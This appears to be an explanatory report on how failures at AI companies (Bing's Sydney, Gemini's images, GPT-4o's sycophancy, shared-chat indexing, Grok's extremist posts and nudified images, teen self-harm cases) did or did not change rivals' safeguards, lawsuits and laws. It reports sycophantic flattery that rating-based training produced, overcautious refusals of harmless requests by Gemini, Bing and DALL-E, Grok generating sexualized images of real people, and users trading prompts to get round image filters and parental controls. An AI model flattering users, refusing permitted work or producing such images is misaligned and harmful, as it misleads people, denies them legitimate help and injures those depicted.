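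Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on March 21, about a month after Microsoft introduced the limits, and Bard had one too. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google vice presidents Hsiao and Collins (2023) listed "capping the number of exchanges in a dialogue" among its safeguards and said the aim was to keep conversations helpful and on topic. They did not mention Bing. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), a reporter who had seen a demonstration explained that language models are more likely to go wrong in long conversations, and gave Bing's weirder answers as an example.

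A cap on conversation length takes little engineering work, so Google could have added one after reading about Sydney. But Google had been working on Bard for months and on the underlying model for years, so its engineers may have already known about the problem. Short conversations also cost less to run. Bard's factual error in a promotional video that February embarrassed Google and may have made it more cautious in general, although a cap doesn't prevent factual errors. Sydney's influence on Bard is therefore plausible but unproven.

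The limit did not become an industry norm, and chatbots now routinely hold much longer conversations. In April, Microsoft (2023) published its approach to responsible AI for Bing, but the document covered only Bing.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google gave Gemini, Bard's successor, the ability to generate images of people. Some users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google turned the feature off about three weeks after launching it.

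Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes for the failure. Google had tuned Gemini to show people of different ethnicities when a user asked for, say, football players, but hadn't allowed for requests where variety made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, also wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid "traps" it had seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and pictures of real people. He didn't say whose generators he meant, but other companies' tools had been public for well over a year, so Google was probably learning at least partly from its competitors' failures. This tuning may have contributed to the unnecessary refusals, though Raghavan didn't say so.

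Some rivals had the same flaw. About a week after Google's pause, Axios reported that Meta's image generator also produced historically inaccurate pictures, and in March Semafor found similar mistakes in Adobe's Firefly. Neither company seems to have fixed the problem before reporters found it. This is only weak evidence that they ignored Google's failure, because the problem was slow to fix. Google didn't bring back images of people until late August, and at first only for paying users.

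In July 2025, a US executive order on "woke AI" in government told federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of accuracy and ideological neutrality. Without naming Google, the order cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. The rule applies to any lab that wants to sell language models to the US government. It came 17 months after the failure, under a new administration that already opposed diversity programs, so Gemini's pictures were at most one reason for it.

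### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update gave competitors far more to learn from, because the company explained in some detail how its testing had failed. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it had decided the model was too eager to please, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

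OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. For this update, it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. Those ratings can favor sycophancy because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, had together weakened the influence of the main score that limited sycophancy.

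OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its standard test questions generally gave good results, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.
- It had tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. A test of whether users like a model is a poor way to catch one that flatters them.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reaction, which it later called "the wrong call."

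Before this, the tests that could stop an OpenAI launch mostly covered people using the model to cause harm. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress. It now promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Like Microsoft after Code Red, OpenAI responded to a failure with a policy meant to catch later problems in advance.

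Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects explanations from OpenAI staff, including the head of model behavior, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. Any lab that trained on user ratings could have used these explanations to check its own process.

Rivals did report on sycophancy in release documents after this. Anthropic included several sycophancy tests in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published on May 22, 2025. xAI gave a sycophancy score in its model card for Grok 4 that August, and in November Google said that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than its earlier models.

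OpenAI's scandal probably encouraged some of this reporting, but Anthropic is a poor example. Its researchers had published work on sycophancy since 2022, and its system card came out less than four weeks after the rollback, so much of the testing was probably already planned. xAI and Google had more time to react, but neither has said that it was responding to OpenAI's experience, and sycophancy had become a popular research topic anyway. OpenAI had also promised to delay launches over sycophancy, and a lab can publish a sycophancy score without being willing to do that. Cross-lab test scores don't clearly show that the whole industry improved.

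### Shared conversations in search engines

A much simpler failure that summer is the clearest test of whether rivals check themselves. ChatGPT let users create a public link to a conversation and tick a box to make it discoverable by search engines. Many people apparently ticked the box without understanding what it did. Willison (2025) used the episode in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* to show how difficult privacy settings are to design.

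Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations through Google, according to The Washington Times (2025). On July 31 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option to make conversations discoverable on Google. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* reported that the option was gone by the next morning. OpenAI called the feature a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*).

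Any lab whose chatbot had a sharing button could have checked for the same problem in minutes by searching Google for the part of the web address that all its shared conversations had in common. Managers couldn't reasonably say that their model was different, because the model didn't cause the problem, and fixing it required no retraining.

xAI did not do this, or did nothing about what it found. After the news about ChatGPT, Grok's account on X posted that Grok had no such sharing feature, and Musk reposted this with the words "Grok ftw" (for the win). Grok did have a sharing button. On August 20, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 shared Grok conversations. Some X users had been warning about it since January. xAI was therefore advertising a safeguard it didn't have.

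In September, Forbes found just under 600 Claude conversations through Google. Anthropic said that it blocked search engines from crawling its site and did not give them lists of shared conversations. It said search engines had found these conversations because users had posted the links elsewhere online. This is technically plausible, because a search engine that is asked not to read a page may still list the page's address if it finds the address on another site. To keep the page out of the results, the site can require a login or add a "noindex" tag, but the tag works only if the search engine is allowed to read the page.

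The three products therefore had different faults:

| Product | What the user did | What was supposed to keep search engines away | Conversations reporters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Created a link and ticked a box | Leaving the box unticked | Nearly 4,500 |
| Grok | Created a link | Nothing | More than 370,000 |
| Claude | Created a link | A request not to crawl the pages | Just under 600 |

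The counts are weak evidence of which design was safest, because they depend on how many people shared conversations and how the reporters searched. But xAI clearly had a worse fault than OpenAI, since its users got no separate choice about whether shared conversations could appear in search engines. Anthropic had already taken a precaution, and its staff may have assumed it was enough. If they had searched for their own shared links after OpenAI's announcement, they would probably have found that it was not.

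OpenAI also had a warning from a rival's earlier failure. In September 2023, people noticed shared Bard conversations in Google's search results, and Google said it hadn't intended this and was working to block them. OpenAI's feature was different because it made conversations searchable on purpose and asked users first. Still, this kind of exposure had been public knowledge for almost two years, and three more companies had the problem in the summer of 2025. No law or common standard for shared conversations followed.

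### Grok's extremist posts

Grok had two other scandals in 2025, both over what it posted on X. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions, and promised to publish the instructions and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In July Grok posted praise of Hitler and antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts, apologized, and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. The update included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

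Competitors had little to fix, because the fault came largely from instructions xAI had written for Grok. Staff at other labs instead criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 that same week without a safety report. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible." Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission reckless and said it broke with the practice of other major labs. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August.

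Publishing a safety report with a new model was therefore already an industry norm, though a looser one than the criticism implied. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. The criticism put pressure on xAI, not on its rivals. If that pressure led xAI to publish the model card, the scandal helped the company catch up with a practice that other labs already usually followed.

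### Grok's sexualized images

xAI's biggest scandal came at the end of 2025, when X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok edited the pictures and posted them publicly. At the peak it produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or revealing images an hour, according to an estimate by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh that The Decoder reported. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, based on research by a campaign group.

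xAI had been warned by a failure of its own. In May 2025 an investigative report had shown Grok responding to requests such as "remove her clothes," as Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* recalled. According to documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of that year.

#### xAI's restrictions

On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, Nolan (2026) reported. But the limit applied only to requests made in public replies to Grok. Free users could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its app, and nothing changed in the separate Grok app, according to TechSpot (2026). On January 14, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also said it would block users from generating such images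 where they were illegal, according to DW.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs and made-up stories of abuse. In the first round, it produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts, and in 31 of those cases the reporters had said the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated, according to Malwarebytes. In a second round, after the reporters had asked xAI for comment, Grok produced them for 29 of 43 prompts. X and xAI didn't answer questions about whether they had changed anything between the rounds, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

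The success rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but the prompts may have differed between rounds, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Grok improved. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit images on the platform. In July, UK MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

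#### Whether other image tools had the same weakness

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused and usually warned against making such images without consent. This suggests Grok's weakness was unusual, but the prompts also made refusing easier because the reporters had deliberately described abuse. Someone who actually wanted such an image would have no reason to mention that the person shown in it objected.

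Rivals had a milder version of the problem. In December 2025, before the worst of the Grok scandal, WIRED reported that people were using Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. Users traded prompts and techniques on a Reddit thread (Mwende, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, 2025). A US Senate letter cited both this report and the requests to Grok (Office of Senator Schiff, *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media*, 2026).

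After the Grok scandal, OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT that let users generate intimate images with carefully written prompts. A cybersecurity firm had found the flaw and reported it to OpenAI. The scandal may have prompted the firm to look, or OpenAI to act quickly. But OpenAI had already had bad publicity from the WIRED report, and it would probably have fixed a reported flaw of this kind anyway.

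#### Regulators and the new law

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California opened an investigation on January 14, according to PBS. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X's app from their stores.

The UK regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on January 12. It could fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is more. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and had still not reached a finding (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). During the investigation, it noticed that X sometimes showed pornography to users who hadn't proved their age. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, much faster than it dealt with Grok's images. Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the UK's Online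 Safety Act doesn't cover it (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item."

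The law most likely to affect rivals is a new ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes in the EU's AI Act. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed on it on May 7, "in the wake of the Grok scandal," according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) also traced the ban directly to Grok and credited a group of 57 members of the parliament with pushing for it. As focusing-event theory predicts, the scandal gave people who wanted a rule an opportunity to get one, and they could easily add it to the AI Act because the EU was already amending it.

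The ban took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers systems that companies build to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also covers general image tools that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent such uses (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Google and OpenAI therefore need adequate safeguards regardless of what they learned from Grok. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

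In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology companies in general that they had only weeks to put measures in place against illegal intimate images. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new ban and would prefer vigorous enforcement of the existing rules. It is too early to say how regulators will apply the ban, and if image tools improve in 2027, it will be hard to separate the ban's effect from that of the original scandal.

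### Whether rivals already had safeguards

Rivals may have made no changes in some of these cases because they had already dealt with the problem. This explanation is strong for Grok. Other labs hadn't told their chatbots to be politically incorrect, and their image tools refused the requests Reuters made. It may also explain why Google didn't announce any change after Sydney, since Bard wasn't public yet and Google could build in a limit from the start.

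The objection doesn't hold for sycophancy or historical images, because tests found the same faults in several companies' models. It fails most clearly for shared conversations at xAI, which had no safeguard. Its chatbot's account even posted that the feature didn't exist. Anthropic had a safeguard, but it didn't keep conversations out of Google. So a company that believes it has already solved a rival's problem still has reason to test its solution. The test would have taken little effort here, and neither company seems to have run it in time.

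### Whether publicity teaches firms to refuse too much

Companies may instead overreact to bad publicity and make their products refuse harmless requests. Microsoft clearly did this with Bing for a while. After Microsoft introduced the limits, the chatbot declined to continue the conversation when asked "How are you?" or even "What is Bing Chat?", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

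There is less evidence that companies overreact to someone else's failure. At launch, Bard refused to give any medical information, including how to spot signs of cancer. Smithsonian Magazine reported that a Google employee called it duller than its competitors but said it didn't go off the rails. But Google had many reasons besides Sydney to be cautious, including years of internal concern about chatbots.

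GZERO Media asked OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, for an American soldier in World War II, and it refused on the grounds that the image might glorify or trivialize something sensitive. This is weak evidence that the Gemini scandal changed DALL-E's behavior, because nobody had made the same request before the scandal for comparison, and a chatbot's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. Gemini's refusals are better evidence of a reaction to earlier failures, because Raghavan acknowledged both that Google had tuned it to avoid earlier tools' problems and that it had become too cautious. It is still an inference that the tuning caused the excess caution.

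Overcaution can also bring bad publicity, as Google found with Gemini. Users complain when a popular product becomes less useful, and Microsoft loosened Bing's limits within weeks. A restriction that few users notice can last much longer, as the missing gorilla label in Google Photos did.

### Answers to the four questions

The table lists Grok's two kinds of failure separately because rivals had much more reason to check their image tools than to look for instructions like those xAI had given Grok.

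| Failure | How fast did the firm act? | Did rivals have the same flaw? | Did rivals change before an embarrassment of their own? | Did a norm or law follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's "Sydney," February 2023 | Limits ten days after launch | Probably | Perhaps: Google launched Bard with a similar limit | No |
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Paused after about three weeks; returned six months later | Yes, at Meta and Adobe | Apparently not | A US government purchasing rule in 2025, partly |
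| GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | Began the rollback three days after the full release | Yes | Partly: rivals reported on sycophancy, but Anthropic had studied it earlier | More reporting in release documents; no law |
| Shared conversations, summer 2025 | OpenAI removed the option within days | Yes at xAI; a weaker version at Anthropic | No | No |
| Grok's extremist posts, May and July 2025 | Stopped the July update after 16 hours | Little sign of it | They had little to change | Criticism reinforced the norm of publishing safety reports |
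| Grok's sexualized images, from December 2025 | Partial limits from January 9; tests still found failures after January 14 | Yes, but milder | Unclear: OpenAI closed a gap after bad publicity of its own | An EU ban from December 2026 |

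## Teenagers, self-harm and chatbots: how restrictions spread between companies

In October 2024 a mother sued a small chatbot company over her son's suicide. By the end of 2025 OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all had safeguards for young or suicidal users, several of them announced within weeks of each other. Nothing comparable followed Sydney or the GPT-4o rollback. But by then most of these companies had also faced lawsuits, regulators' questions or bad publicity of their own, so the order of events matters in judging whether they were responding to the first company's failure.

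### The first lawsuit

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had used it heavily. Her lawsuit alleged that the company and its founders had knowingly marketed a predatory chatbot to children, according to a statement by the advocacy group Common Sense Media (2024). Google was also a defendant because it had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired the founders.

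Character.AI announced changes to keep minors out of sexual conversations on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In December two Texas families also sued, alleging that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old that killing his parents was a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time, CBS News reported. Within days the company introduced a separate model for teenagers and a pop-up that directed users to a suicide lifeline when a conversation mentioned self-harm, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

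The parents in both cases said they hadn't known their children were using the app. In March 2025 Character.AI began offering parents reports on their teenagers' activity. The reports were optional, and a teenager could cut off a parent's access at any time, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

Teenagers confided in general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, though larger labs could still see this as a problem with companion apps. Character.AI's interim chief executive encouraged that view by telling Axios that the company was on the entertainment side of AI, as opposed to the "utility side." In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, which gave other labs a legal reason to pay attention.

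### Meta's guidelines and the Raine lawsuit

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have flirtatious conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed those passages. On August 25, the attorneys general of 44 US states and territories wrote to about a dozen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They cited the report about Meta and warned that they would hold companies responsible for knowingly harming children.

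Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI the next day. Their son, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide in April. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death and systematically isolated him from his family, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025).

The Raines sued OpenAI about ten months after Garcia filed her lawsuit. In that time OpenAI had not launched parental controls or a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, although Character.AI had introduced something similar to each. OpenAI later said it had started building tools for families earlier in 2025, but it hasn't said that Garcia's lawsuit prompted the work.

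One exception came in early August 2025, three weeks before the Raine lawsuit, when OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long conversations. Character.AI already had a notification after an hour. But social media apps had used such reminders for years, and OpenAI had recently been criticized for a model that flattered people and reinforced their delusions, so it could have added them without Character.AI's example.

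### The announcements of September 2025

On the day the Raine lawsuit was filed, OpenAI published a promise to do better at helping people in crisis (Belanger, 2025, *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*). A week later, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that within a month parents could link their account to their teenager's, switch off features and get an alert if the teenager seemed to be in acute distress. The company also said it would start sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which take longer to answer and, in its tests, followed safety rules more consistently.

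News reports presented Meta's changes alongside OpenAI's. Claims Journal reported that Meta was now blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or inappropriate romance with teenagers, and was referring them to expert resources. Meta had first announced this on August 29, three days after the Raine lawsuit was filed.

Meta had bad publicity of its own on both subjects before it acted. The part about romance clearly matched its own scandal. The part about self-harm was not necessarily a response to OpenAI's, because on August 28 the Washington Post had reported on tests by Common Sense Media in which Meta's chatbot helped teenage accounts plan suicide.

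On September 11 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. Five days later OpenAI said it would build a system to estimate users' ages and send those under 18 to a more restricted version of ChatGPT. On September 29 it launched parental controls, 34 days after the Raine lawsuit.

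OpenAI's controls were more extensive than Character.AI's. Parents could set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and turn off voice, memory or image generation, according to *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A teenager's linked account automatically got less sexual, violent and graphic content, and only the parents could change that setting. If software detected signs of self-harm, trained staff would review the case and decide whether to alert the parents. A teenager could unlink the account, but OpenAI would tell the parents.

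### Character.AI's ban

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI went much further and said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of chat a day, and it planned to replace the chats with tools for making videos and stories, Fortune (2025) reported. The change would affect about 10 percent of its 20 million users, or roughly two million people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

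The company said it made the decision because of news reports about teenagers and chatbots, questions from regulators, and advice from safety experts and parents. It did not mention the lawsuits, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that it doesn't comment on pending litigation. The day before, two senators had announced a bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors. eWeek reported that the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, hoped the decision "raises the bar for everybody else."

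Meta came closest to following. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters but still let them use its general assistant. It said the suspension would last until a new version with parental controls was ready. It had first described those controls in October 2025.

OpenAI instead built a product for teenagers. ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, limits conversations about suicide, self-harm and romance, and bars the chatbot from suggesting that it has feelings, according to Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*. OpenAI automatically moves users to this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

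### What Google and Anthropic did

Google had some of these measures before the Raine lawsuit. In February 2025 it announced that it would use machine learning to estimate the ages of US account holders across its products. That spring, while Character.AI was under pressure to restrict children's access, Google began opening Gemini to children under 13 whose parents managed their accounts. Parents could switch the chatbot off.

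Anthropic has required Claude's users to be at least 18 since it opened the chatbot to the public in 2023. In December 2025 it described software that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and shows a banner with sources of help. It also said it was developing a way to detect less obvious signs that a user was a minor. Until then it had mostly relied on users to confirm their age, and closed accounts when people revealed they were under 18.

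Anthropic is the best example here of a lab that acted before a comparable embarrassment of its own. But the Raine lawsuit could not have influenced its decision to work with ThroughLine, a company that connects people to crisis lines, because Anthropic had disclosed that work in June 2025, two months before the suit. Garcia's lawsuit could have influenced the decision.

### Who introduced each measure first

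The table compares these five companies only. It counts days between announcements, because companies often released features gradually.

| Measure | First | Who followed, and when | The follower's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental controls or reports | Character.AI, late March 2025 | Google, about 40 days later; OpenAI, about 160 days later; Meta, for AI characters, about 200 days later | Google was opening Gemini to younger children; OpenAI and Meta wanted to help parents guide teenagers |
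| Age estimation | Google, February 2025 | OpenAI, about 215 days later; Character.AI, 43 days after OpenAI; Anthropic, 50 days after Character.AI | OpenAI wanted to treat teenagers differently from adults; the other two had age limits to enforce |
| Crisis pop-ups and routing | Character.AI's pop-up, by December 12, 2024 | OpenAI's routing to reasoning models, 264 days later; Anthropic's banner, 371 days later | Better answers for people in distress, and a quicker way to reach human help |
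| Bans on teenagers' companion chats | Character.AI, October 2025 | Meta, 86 days later, as a temporary suspension | Meta was preparing a version with parental controls |

The order of events is less clear than the table suggests. ChatGPT was suggesting crisis lines before the Raine lawsuit, and Meta had offered parental supervision on Instagram for years. The last row omits Anthropic because its age limit covers all of Claude and predates the scandals.

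### Imitation

None of the companies that acted later cited a competitor's feature as the reason. The designs also differ too much to suggest direct copying. For example, Character.AI gave parents a report, while OpenAI gave them settings and alerts. Meta's suspension of AI characters is more like Character.AI's ban, but Meta presented it as a step toward reopening the feature.

Shared suppliers may have helped similar measures spread, because a lab needs much less pressure to add a working service it can buy. Character.AI combined its own age-estimation model with tools from companies such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. OpenAI also uses Persona to check adults' ages. OpenAI and Anthropic both use ThroughLine. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) mentioned that partnership on December 18, the same day Anthropic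 described its own.

### Fear of similar lawsuits

Character.AI and OpenAI each published safety promises on the day a family sued it. The evidence that lawsuits frightened competitors is weaker, because OpenAI released few safeguards in the ten months after Garcia sued Character.AI.

The risk to competitors grew after that. Lawyers for families can argue that any chatbot company designed its product to build emotional dependence and failed to protect vulnerable users. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Families also sued Google over a chatbot it didn't run. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

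Fear of lawsuits would also explain why companies rarely cite a rival's case. A lab that said it had changed its chatbot because of Adam Raine's death would be admitting that it knew its own product might be dangerous, and plaintiffs could use that admission against it. The lack of references to competitors in these announcements is therefore weak evidence that the companies ignored each other.

### Government action

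Regulators could question several companies at once, which the lawsuits couldn't do. The FTC (2025) sent its orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested for harm before and after release, enforced age limits, designed characters and made money from users' attention. Each company had to answer, even if it had not been in the news. But the inquiry was a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, and Anthropic did not receive an order.

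The orders came nine days after OpenAI's plan of September 2, so they can't have prompted it, but they may have influenced the company's announcement about age estimation. State officials probably influenced OpenAI too, since it said it had consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about parental controls. Both attorneys general had unusual leverage at the time because OpenAI needed them not to block its plan to restructure as a business.

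Character.AI acknowledged a government's influence most clearly, naming regulators' questions among its reasons for the ban. Axios concluded in *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* that companies were racing to add their own safeguards before regulators imposed others.

#### California's first chatbot law

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, turned some of the voluntary measures into legal duties. A state senator had introduced it that January, after Garcia's lawsuit and before Adam Raine's death, and Garcia campaigned for it. From January 1, 2026, it required companies that run companion chatbots to:

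- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish the procedure;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable steps to keep it from showing those minors sexually explicit images.

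People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York had a similar but narrower law in force from November 2025.

SB 243 makes it harder to tell why companies took safety measures late that year. Anthropic's banner and OpenAI's new crisis-line partnership both became public two weeks before the law took effect. The law defines a companion chatbot broadly enough that it may cover general-purpose assistants, so both labs had a reason to prepare. It did not require a ban like Character.AI's, and on the day Newsom signed it, he vetoed a bill that could have kept children off many companion chatbots.

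#### New laws and lawsuits in 2026

Raine's mother, Maria, campaigned for stricter rules, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California*. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to have safety plans and alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Companies that fail to act could face liability. OpenAI first offered self-harm alerts to parents who linked their accounts, and the law requires its competitors to provide them in California too.

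OpenAI supported the bill and had good commercial reasons to. A company that restricts teenagers on its own may lose them to a rival, as Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, said when introducing the panel discussion *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (Brookings, 2026). A law removes that disadvantage, and complying costs less for a company that has already built the features.

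States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate lawsuits on October 14 that share large identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also describe sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to keep people using the product. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, OpenAI replied that it had protections many competitors lacked and wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company."

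A social media settlement shows how a lawsuit against one company can be used to restrict its rivals. In August 2026 Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and limit teenagers' daily and late-night use of its apps, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion of that from the states until YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and pay similar amounts, according to *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026).

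Keller's *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026) found no precedent for a company paying states a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama and accepted similar restrictions, some in identical words. The Meta agreement was about Facebook and Instagram, but a chatbot company could offer states the same kind of deal.

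### Whether the measures work

There is little independent evidence that any of this has prevented harm. Parental controls work only if parents use them, and few did on older services. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents used the controls on Snapchat, which had around 20 million teenage users in the United States.

ChatGPT's controls were also easy to avoid. In October 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. OpenAI had acknowledged at launch that someone could deliberately bypass its safeguards. Age estimation partly fixes this, because a teenager with a new account may still end up in the restricted version. But the new account wouldn't have the parent's settings or send the parent alerts.

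Character.AI's ban depends on knowing who is under 18. A guide from the Welsh government's education service, Hwb, written while the company was preparing the ban, noted that users entered their own date of birth and could easily lie. Character.AI promised stronger checks, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about them, though child safety advocates praised the ban. The number of affected accounts, two million, doesn't measure the ban's success because it counts only people the company already believed were minors.

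OpenAI said in October 2025 that, in its own test, an update to ChatGPT's default model had reduced unsatisfactory answers in mental health conversations by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which the journalist Casey Newton calculated was 560,000 people, Axios reported.

#### The families' criticism

Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, called OpenAI's September 2 plan "vague promises to do better" and accused the company's crisis management team of trying to change the subject. He wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to either say unequivocally that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw it, Claims Journal reported.

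OpenAI kept its most specific promise by launching parental controls within the month. It said the work had begun before the lawsuit. Even if that is true, the lawsuit could have moved up the launch, and OpenAI didn't say in its announcements when the controls would otherwise have been ready. In court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It said in November 2025 that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms of use.

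Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND, who had recently tested three chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, welcomed OpenAI's and Meta's changes but called them "incremental steps." He was more concerned that nobody outside the companies could check or enforce them. SB 1119 addresses enforcement by creating legal liability. It will take longer to find out whether parents get useful alerts.

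### Privacy objections to age checks

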